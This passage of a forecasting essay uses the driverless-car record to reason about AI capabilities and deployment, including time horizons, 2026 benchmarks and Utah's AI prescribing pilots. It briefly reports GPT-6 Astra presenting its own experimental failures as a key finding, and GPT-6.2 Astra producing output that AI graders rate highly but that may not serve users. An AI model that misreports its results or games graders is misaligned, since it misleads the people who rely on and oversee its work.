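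Whether the capability stage succeeded also depends on the terms. Christiano said the first service that might have counted for his bet was in Phoenix in 2022. If a suburban service isn't enough, the capability stage failed as well.

### Reference class tennis

Critics say these methods lead to reference class tennis, in which one person compares driverless cars to smartphones, another answers with automatic transmissions, the first replies with Uber, and nobody can show which class is right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, thinks the outside view's reputation comes from much easier problems. Someone who has finished their Christmas shopping late for ten years can predict this year's date from the earlier ones because the years are all alike. A forecaster looking 20 years ahead has perhaps a hundred classes to choose from, and choosing one amounts to assuming the answer.

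The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of using the outside view to dismiss differences between cases. Plato argues that since sleeping comes from waking and waking from sleeping, life must likewise come from death. Phaecrinon objects that the two cases are different. Plato answers that researchers have shown that the outside view predicts better, and accuses Phaecrinon of listing differences to escape an obvious conclusion.

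Yudkowsky tests a reference class by asking whether the new case differs from its members more than they differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. The capability classes in the worked example fail this test. A driverless taxi differs more from a lift or a metro train than those two differ from each other, and more from a Go program than a Go program differs from a speech recogniser. So Park's results for British roads give very little support to the 12%.

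Defenders reply that several weak classes are safer than one, and that people reason so badly from details that even a mediocre class may do better. They also point to forecasting tournaments, where the best forecasters do well at predicting political events even though those events could belong to many different classes. This is a fair answer for questions a year or so ahead, but it is weaker for a question seven years ahead about something that has never happened.

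The worked example narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Once both sides accept the classes and their probabilities, they can argue only about the weights. Moving most of the weight from the low-probability end to the high-probability end raises the answer from 4% to 29%. But no choice of weights gives more than 43%, so someone defending 60% has to propose another class, dispute a particular probability or point to inside evidence. Someone determined will dispute the probabilities, and that argument can go on for a long time because they are mostly judgments, but both sides will know which number they disagree about.

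### What people mean by an outside view

In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed what researchers had learned from a large forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and warmly recommended the outside view. Two years later he wanted people to stop using the term. He had heard them apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models by intuition, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing a claim because it sounded weird. The evidence for the outside view came mainly from counting outcomes in a class of similar cases, so it did little to support the other methods. He didn't object to those methods, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

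Some readers disagreed. One answered that most people already make clear what they mean, and that the methods are alike in relying on statistical patterns instead of a causal model of the case. This reader thought that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" solves most of the problem, and worried that people who gave up a crude outside view might replace it with a confident story about how events will unfold, which would be worse.

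Kokotajlo has the better case for anything written down, because naming the method takes only a few words and shows a reader how to check it. In the worked example, the 12% comes from analogies, and the 60% for machine skills comes partly from extrapolating a trend. The forecaster also defers to investors by treating General Motors' purchase of Cruise as good news, and to experts by giving weight to the industry's doubts. If the forecaster called all of this "the outside view", nobody could tell which part had gone wrong.

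The distinction also helps explain Christiano's original forecast. He was correcting for overconfidence he suspected in others. Many people would call that reasoning an outside view, but he didn't count how often such technologies had arrived within seven years, whereas Kahneman's curriculum expert recalled some actual teams.

### Weights chosen after the event

Anyone who works through the ten-city question today knows how it ended, and this affects which analogies they choose and how they split the question, as well as the weights. Fibre broadband looks like a natural comparison for rollout now that Waymo has spent years preparing one city after another, but few people would have thought of it in 2016. Splitting the question into capability, approval and rollout also comes easily to someone who has watched a working service take more than five years to spread from one city to ten.

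Evidence for a past date can mistakenly include facts that weren't public yet. Google's Austin ride with nobody at the wheel took place in October 2015, but Google didn't make it public until December 2016, so an outside forecaster couldn't have used it in April 2016.

For the same reason, the example's final 22% is not evidence that the procedure works, even though its Brier score of about 0.05 is much better than the 0.36 for Christiano's forecast. Someone who knows that an event didn't happen can always find a reasonable-looking way to reach a low number. With slightly different ratings and classes, the same steps would have given 40%, and nobody would have called that unreasonable in 2016.

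Equal weights prevent a forecaster from cheating in the choice of weights, but not in the choice of classes and probabilities. Green and Armstrong had a better safeguard. Most of the conflicts they used were already over, so they disguised those, asked the experts whether they recognised them, and threw out the responses in the eight cases where someone did. A disguise is unlikely to work for driverless taxis, so a fair test of the procedure needs a technology whose outcome nobody knows yet, and forecasters who write down and date their classes and ratings in advance.

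## Using the driverless car record to forecast AI capabilities

People now use driverless cars as a reference class for forecasting what other AI systems will be able to do. The best-known argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, who worked at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought at the time that the technology was very close. About six years later, Waymo opened to the public in one suburb.

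Karpathy explains the delay with his "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. A demonstration needs only the first nine, but a product whose failures hurt people needs several more, so an impressive demonstration can come many years before a useful system. This experience is one reason he talks about a decade of AI agents rather than a year.

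He applies the argument only to some jobs. He says mistakes are tolerable in casual programming but not in software that handles millions of people's personal data, so he puts serious software engineering in the same group as driving.

### Whether driving is a typical job

When Paul Christiano conceded his bets in 2023, he argued that people were reading too much into one example. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most minutes are easy and the work consists largely of not failing in the rare hard ones. A driver makes a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them, while software engineers can write tests, reconsider and fix their mistakes.

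He also questioned the assumption that driving is easy and that AI should have mastered it long before harder problems like engineering. Humans evolved to perceive the world and react quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as science is, or harder. If so, we can learn little from slow progress on cars about how long AI will take to do anything else.

Karpathy and Christiano disagree less than it seems. Both think that unreliability holds a technology back when errors have serious consequences and are hard to catch. They disagree about how many jobs fit that description, and in particular about whether software work does. Christiano also accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expected this gap throughout machine learning.

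He compared the ten-city question with a forecast of transformative AI, by which he meant systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. He gave transformative AI a 30% chance by July 2033, about the probability he thought he should have given to ten cities. But he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI, far more than he had spent on cars. The AI researchers he most respected also thought 30% was too low, whereas the people he knew in the car industry had thought 30% was too high.

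Anyone who learned from the car bets to trust insiders more should therefore expect transformative AI sooner. This counts against citing driverless cars as a general reason for caution. The two groups of insiders aren't quite comparable, though, because Christiano chose the AI researchers partly for their track records, and people who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

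One of his readers pointed out another difference. Developers can improve a neural network by making it bigger, but a car has to carry the computer that runs it and power it from the battery, which limits how big the network can be. A language model in a data centre doesn't have this limit. By the reader's rough figures, Tesla's chip draws 36 watts, so it uses 0.36 kWh in ten hours of driving, or less than 1% of a 55 kWh battery. A computer that drew ten times as much power would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and one that drew a hundred times as much would reduce it by about two-thirds.

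Hardware now matters less than this suggests, and time matters more. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to run on a single graphics card, and it scored 75.56 on a hard test of unfamiliar games. But the model had nine hours for the test, while a car has about a second to react to a cyclist.

### How long each nine takes

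Karpathy's rule describes how much work each nine takes, but a forecaster needs to know how much calendar time it takes. The most useful data come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

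METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, using public scores on nine existing benchmarks instead of new experiments. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the model is

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h/t))

Here h is the system's time horizon, t is the time a human needs for the task, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the system has a 50% chance of success. When only an overall score was published for a benchmark, METR assumed β was 0.6, the average for software tasks. With that value, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

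| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but driving improved several times more slowly than the others.

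METR calculated the driving figure separately, using disengagements that Tesla owners report to a tracking website. It took the average distance between disengagements, weighted city and highway driving equally, and converted miles into minutes at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69), because a car that fails at a constant rate has an even chance of lasting 0.69 times its average time between failures. Owners may turn the system on only where they trust it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't get the data it needed from Waymo.

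The other estimates have problems too. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so one researcher timed himself on maths problems and used his practice for job interviews to estimate how long coding problems take. Questions about longer videos were barely harder than questions about shorter ones, so METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon for them. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them, and people may build benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon. Nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the US, hardly appear in benchmarks.

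METR's curve implies Karpathy's rule. Adding a nine means cutting failures to a tenth. Once failures are rare, doing this on tasks of a fixed length takes about 3.8 doublings of the time horizon (ln(10)/0.6), however many nines the system already has. For a car that fails at a constant rate, one more nine means ten times the distance between failures, or about 3.3 doublings of that distance. The table shows how long one more nine takes at each doubling time.

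| Evidence | Doubling time | Time for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla owners' reports, from METR | 20 months | 5½ years |
| Waymo's California filings, 2015–2020 | 13 months | 3½ years |
| Karpathy's guess about Tesla, 2017–2022 | Not given | 20 to 30 months |
| Software tasks, 2019–2025 | 6½ months | About 2 years |
| Software tasks at the faster pace of 2024 | 4 months | 15 months |

Each nine can therefore require a constant amount of work in both fields and still take four times as long in one as in the other. The evidence in the table is also imprecise, since Karpathy's guess would make driving about as quick as software.

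The software rows extrapolate METR's curve well beyond its data. The curve implies that a system's horizon is about five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, which matches what Kwa, West and colleagues found. At 99% it would be about 200 times shorter, so a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend to be similar at higher reliability.

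Newer measurements cover software only. In January, METR (2026) repeated its estimates with a larger set of tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. In May it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. For other fields METR still refers readers to the 2025 study, so the comparison between driving and software is more than a year old.

### What happened to the benchmarks in 2026

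ARC-AGI-3, the test given to Frieder's model, is a set of simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the player's number of moves with the number people needed on their first try, so 100% means completing every level in no more moves than they did. These scores are the best on the standard setup, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes.

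| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| By early December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first two figures come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the third from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

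Zeng and colleagues supply the best evidence for Christiano's point about checking. In July they wrapped existing models in software that made them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and revise it when a prediction failed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this software and 95.35% with it. The researchers also reran games that first scored below 80, using more computing effort, and kept the better result. Retrying is a reasonable way to solve a puzzle, but a driverless car has to complete each trip safely the first time.

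AI also progressed outside games. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record, ahead of that trend. Models' strengths also differ by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

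Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the claim that useful results come many years after impressive demonstrations. A proof has to be right only once, and others can check it, so it doesn't matter how many attempts failed first. By contrast, finishing a DARPA race once was little evidence that a car could carry passengers.

### Whether models can do a job

Karpathy could reply that most of these results are demonstrations, and that his argument predicts impressive demonstrations. Epoch AI tested something closer to a product by giving models work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65% of those standards on average, but that a manager would have rejected or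 sent back the work on every task.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's own index. The models tended to rely on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, and extra attempts help little when a model can't tell good work from bad.

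Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered, so models will always be failing the ones that remain, and "none on any task" sounds worse than it is. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The scores are more informative than the pass rate. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% within a few weeks.

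These results fit Christiano's version of the argument better than a simple march of nines. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, predicted a similar pattern in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to perform best where answers can be verified.

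### Davidson's forecast of general AI

Forecasters can also ignore both driverless cars and all the benchmarks, and use much broader reference classes. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this most explicitly in *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021). He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knows only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

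Suppose this person gave AGI a 1 in N chance of arriving in the first year. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n)

Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next m years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives

chance of AGI within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Davidson rejected that value because it implies a 50% chance that the first year of research would have succeeded. He chose N using three reference classes: ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures, which are solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

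The table uses the formula to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036, first as of 2020, after 64 years of failure, and then as of the end of 2026.

| Chance in the first year | Seen from 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 170 (conjectures) | 6% | 4% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's choice) | 4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson also made estimates that counted research effort and computing power instead of calendar years. These were higher because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

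The choice of reference class changes the answer about sixfold within his preferred range, much more than the choice of starting year does. If serious attempts began in 2012, with the rise of deep learning, the estimate rises from 4% to 5%. Under Laplace's rule, the same change would raise it from 20% to 64%, which is another good reason not to use that rule.

By 2026 the method's main weakness is obvious. Every figure in the table has fallen since 2020, because the formula updates only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. In that time models went from barely writing working code to proving the Riemann hypothesis, but the formula has no input for such progress. Even the conjecture class has changed, since its base rate describes mathematicians working without AI.

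Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and it can still serve as one. To get from 3% to an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence that is more than 30 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The past six years could plausibly have provided evidence that strong, but they may not have. Someone who finds it obvious that AGI will arrive by 2036 should be able to say which evidence justifies such a large update.

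As with "driverless", whether a forecast has come true can also depend on how its terms are defined. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, which Marcus disputes. It isn't AGI by Davidson's definition, because it can't do the cognitive work of Epoch's staff as well as they do.

### A test for each task

Forecasters using the driverless car record should ask how closely each AI task resembles driving in three respects: whether someone can easily tell when an attempt has failed, whether the system can try again without losing anything, and whether people can limit the harm when an error slips through. None of these conditions holds when a car is about to hit someone. The situation is better when the car can't work out what to do but can stop and request help, which is largely why robotaxi services could open when they did.

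Epoch's basic charts pass all three. Suppose a person needs an hour to make a chart and two minutes to check one. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, the person checks fewer than two charts on average, which takes just over three minutes. At 20%, the person checks five on average, which takes ten minutes and still saves most of the hour. A missed error only requires a correction, so the model becomes useful for these charts long before it can make them reliably.

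Retrying works this well only if failures are random, and often they aren't. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, seven attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. The rate would reach 99% if every task had a 50% chance on each attempt. Checking still helps, because it identifies the tasks that a human has to do.

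Retrying can be harmful when the check accepts some wrong answers. Suppose automated tests accept all correct code but also 5% of wrong answers. With one attempt at each of those tasks, about 5% of the accepted code is wrong. With up to seven attempts, the figure is about 15%, because the model gets seven chances to get a wrong answer accepted on tasks it can't do. Some models seem to be good at getting wrong answers accepted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

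Another of Epoch's tasks, running a pilot experiment, is much closer to driving. GPT-6 Astra ran one and gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the report would have found this plausible, and checking it would have meant going through the runs, which is a good part of the work. A second attempt would have needed the same checking. If Epoch had planned a larger study around the false finding, it could have lost weeks.

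Suppose running the pilot takes a person eight hours and an undetected flaw wastes 400 hours. Using the model without checking its work then saves time only if it fails less than 2% of the time. A 20% success rate was enough for the chart. On METR's curve, going from 20% to 98% on tasks of the same length takes almost nine doublings, or about three years at the pace of 2024 and nearly five at the long-run pace. Two tasks equally hard for a human could therefore become worth automating several years apart.

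Better checks can shorten that gap even if the model doesn't improve. A few lines of code that flagged every run with no answer would have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake. Someone forecasting when AI will run experiments therefore needs to follow the tools for checking those experiments as closely as the models.

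## Using the driverless car record to forecast AI deployment

Even a reliable model changes little until people rely on it. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption takes decades for a technology as general as AI, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Driverless cars are one of their main examples.

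### How safety slows the spread

They compare the cars with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data for improving the software. AlphaZero needed only a few hours to improve this way, while the cars needed over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

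A simple formula shows how much this limit can matter. If each round of trials can be g times as large as the last, going from a cases to b cases takes

rounds = ln(b/a) / ln(g)

Going from 1,000 cases to 10 million takes four rounds if each round can be ten times as large as the last, but more than 13 if each can only be twice as large. At two rounds a year, the expansion would take two years at the faster rate and nearly seven at the slower one.

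Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

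The figure of two decades depends on the starting point. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after Brooks saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, 16 years after the first DARPA race, and 11 years after Google's project began. For most of that time, no car could safely carry passengers without a driver. The wait is therefore good evidence about how long it takes to make a dangerous product reliable. It is poor evidence about how long people take to adopt a reliable one, for which we have only the six years since 2020.

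### Replies and later updates

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. The same team wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. Hospitals may have been wary of sepsis tools, but doctors started using ChatGPT largely without involving their hospitals, and one study found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions. The team also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the loop could go much faster if AI systems learned from as few examples as people do.

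Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a product but hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They also cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

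The gap between 76% and 12% presumably comes from differences in the survey questions. Either way, the doctor still makes the decision, so the chatbot is closer to driver assistance than to a driverless car. Driver assistance reached millions of cars while driverless taxis numbered in the thousands. Chatbot use could likewise spread to every doctor even if no chatbot treats patients alone.

The argument about teenagers is weaker than it looks. New drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and the public accepts this from learners but not from a company's fleet. Some problems also appear only once a product is in use, so even a system that can learn from a single example can't learn from them before then. *Lab vs. Life*, another reply to the essay, mentions Waymo cars that honked at one another at night in a crowded parking lot.

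*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same reference class as earlier technologies. That is correct, and it limits what anyone can learn from slow adoption. In November 2025 both camps signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything top humans can, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025. Since both camps predicted a slow start, a slow start is hardly evidence for either. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have already put in doubt.

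In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems improving themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organizational change limits the pace more than capabilities do. They described driverless cars as something people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers, whereas the 2025 essay attributed the slow rollout to developers having to make the cars safe. A forecaster needs to know which explanation applies, because better software can shorten safety testing but may do little about resistance.

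### Five causes of delay

Forecasters can make more progress by asking which causes of delay apply to a particular product than by arguing about whether AI is normal. It helps to distinguish four kinds of product. An assistant answers questions or writes drafts while a person decides what to do. A checked agent carries out a whole task, and a person reviews the result before it takes effect. An unattended agent acts without that review. A robot acts on the physical world.

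Driverless taxis need a physical fleet. Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars do about 0.006% of American driving, so the company would need around 6 million cars to do a tenth of it. Robots face the same limit, but software doesn't, because a company can release it to everyone at once.

Local approval also slowed the cars. Waymo's 15 cities are in eight states, and each state has its own rules. American states license doctors and lawyers, so an unattended agent doing their work may need permission state by state. Unlike a driverless car, the agent doesn't need mapped streets, and it can serve a whole state as soon as it has permission. A coding agent usually needs permission only from whoever owns the code.

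Liability depends on who makes the final decision. A driver using driver assistance is still responsible for the car, which made it much easier for Tesla to sell the feature widely. People who use AI assistants or checked agents are likewise responsible for the results, as lawyers were when they cited cases that a chatbot had invented. With an unattended agent, someone has to accept responsibility for decisions that nobody reviewed, as Waymo does for its driving.

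Public tolerance of accidents varies more. Narayanan and Kapoor compared Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber and concluded that the safer companies did better because of their safety. Four companies are too few to establish this, and Tesla, which they considered aggressive, has since built up a robotaxi service. More usefully, they point out that a crash is fairly easy to attribute to a car, while a teenager's depression is very hard to attribute to a social media recommendation algorithm. One accident stopped Cruise, but when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours in 2025, its owner took it down briefly and millions of people went on using it.

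The last cause is operating cost. Robotaxi companies pay for cars, depots, remote staff and miles driven without passengers. An assistant costs little per answer. When a person checks an agent's work, the reviewer's time is often the main cost, so the agent's owner has a strong incentive to stop reviewing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every action, that person will often approve them without really checking, or the product will lose to a less safe one.

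| Cause of delay | Assistant | Checked agent | Unattended agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical fleet | No | No | No | Yes |
| Local approval | Rarely | Rarely | In licensed professions | In public places |
| Liability | Mostly the user's | Mostly the reviewer's | The operator's | The operator's or maker's |
| Reaction to accidents | Usually mild | Usually mild | Strong if people can trace the harm | Strong |
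| Operating cost | Low | The reviewer's time | Low, apart from audits and failures | High |

The driverless car record therefore applies best to robots in public places, fairly well to unattended agents in licensed professions, and badly to assistants.

### Users, software releases and a shelved model

AI assistants have spread like consumer electronics. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), a total that may include products other than ChatGPT.

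The fast Bass curve, in which half of the eventual buyers adopt within 6.6 years, describes this growth fairly well. If the curve starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the eventual market is 5.5 billion people, roughly everyone online, it gives about 180 million users in late 2023, about 770 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. The market size was derived from the 2026 user figure, so the curve had to match that year, but its match in 2025 was not guaranteed.

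The number of users is a poor measure of how much they use a product or what they achieve with it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Similarly, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

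One explanation is that writing code was only part of the work. Suppose it makes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. Then

increase in releases = 1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

For releases to be 1.3 times as high, f has to be about 36%. At that value, even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% unless testing, reviewing and deciding what to build also got faster. Or much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In either case, a forecaster who used coding activity to predict new software would have been far too optimistic.

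Developers' own safety tests can also delay releases. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month, so the public waited only about a month longer for a new model. The disruption was far smaller than at Cruise, but a shelved model can delay every product its developer would have built on it, whereas Waymo kept driving after Cruise stopped.

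### Unattended AI in medicine

Utah is running the closest medical equivalent to a driverless launch. In January 2026 it approved a pilot in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions, according to Deseret News (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the software renew drugs a clinician has already prescribed, but not start new ones, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

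The pilot has three phases. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says that in phase one a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and that in phase two a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, partly because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to News From The States.

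Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has numerical tests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's software must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which the doctors check before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. After that, doctors check a random sample each month. Doctronic says its own system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. A system with a true agreement rate of 99% would have an 89% chance of passing Legion's first test but only a 46% chance of passing the second.

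Passing both tests would provide little evidence about rare, dangerous errors. Even if none occurred in all 1,250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 417, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. But evidence on prescriptions accumulates much faster than evidence on fatal crashes. To show that dangerous errors happen less than once in 100,000 requests, a service would need about 300,000 requests without one. At 1,000 requests a day, that would take ten months.

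This works only if someone notices the errors. The licensing board worries that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated drugs for months or years. Nobody would report that as an incident, so the lack of serious reports doesn't answer the board's objection. The right comparison is with human doctors, who also renew some prescriptions on limited information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made this comparison when discussing whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

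Utah has kept expanding the experiment. In October, WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that the state had authorized an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, although doctors must still review every case. By then there were four pilots and two health systems had joined, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

### A forecast for ten states

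Consider the question of whether AI will prescribe without a clinician's sign-off in ten US states by 2031. The terms could be:

> By 31 December 2031, at least ten US states will each have a service in which software issues or renews prescriptions and sends them to a pharmacy before any clinician has reviewed the request. The service must be open to any adult resident who qualifies medically, and it must have run this way for 90 days and issued at least 1,000 prescriptions in the state. A clinician may review the request afterwards.

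The last sentence matters because Doctronic's second phase would count under these terms but wouldn't if they ruled out all review. The doctor's name could also cause a problem. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician's name goes on each renewed prescription. If that counted as a sign-off, even a renewal that no doctor had seen might not qualify.

The count today is probably zero or one. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah in July as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. That is true of what the state has authorized, but Utah counts only if one of its pilots has stopped requiring approval beforehand.

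The forecast has three stages:

- Start: by the end of 2028, a service has run for a year in some state without review beforehand.
- Approval: if so, ten states allow such services by the end of 2030.
- Rollout: if so, services that meet the terms are running in ten states by the end of 2031.

The ratings and probabilities in the table are judgments, and the weights follow from the ratings as they did for the ten-city question.

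| Stage | Class | Similarity (0–10) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Medical machines and software that act without a specialist | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Start | Driverless taxi services | 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Approval | Pharmacists' right to prescribe contraceptives | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Approval | Driverless taxis, state by state | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Approval | Medical cannabis | 2 | 20% | 20% |
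| Rollout | Online medical services | 7 | 70% | 90% |
| Rollout | Medical automation that few hospitals bought | 3 | 30% | 40% |

The medical machines include a success and a failure. In 2018 US regulators allowed software called IDx-DR to screen diabetics for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. In 2013 they had approved Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients without an anaesthetist, but its maker withdrew it in 2016 because few hospitals wanted it. Because Sedasys failed after approval, it also belongs in the rollout stage.

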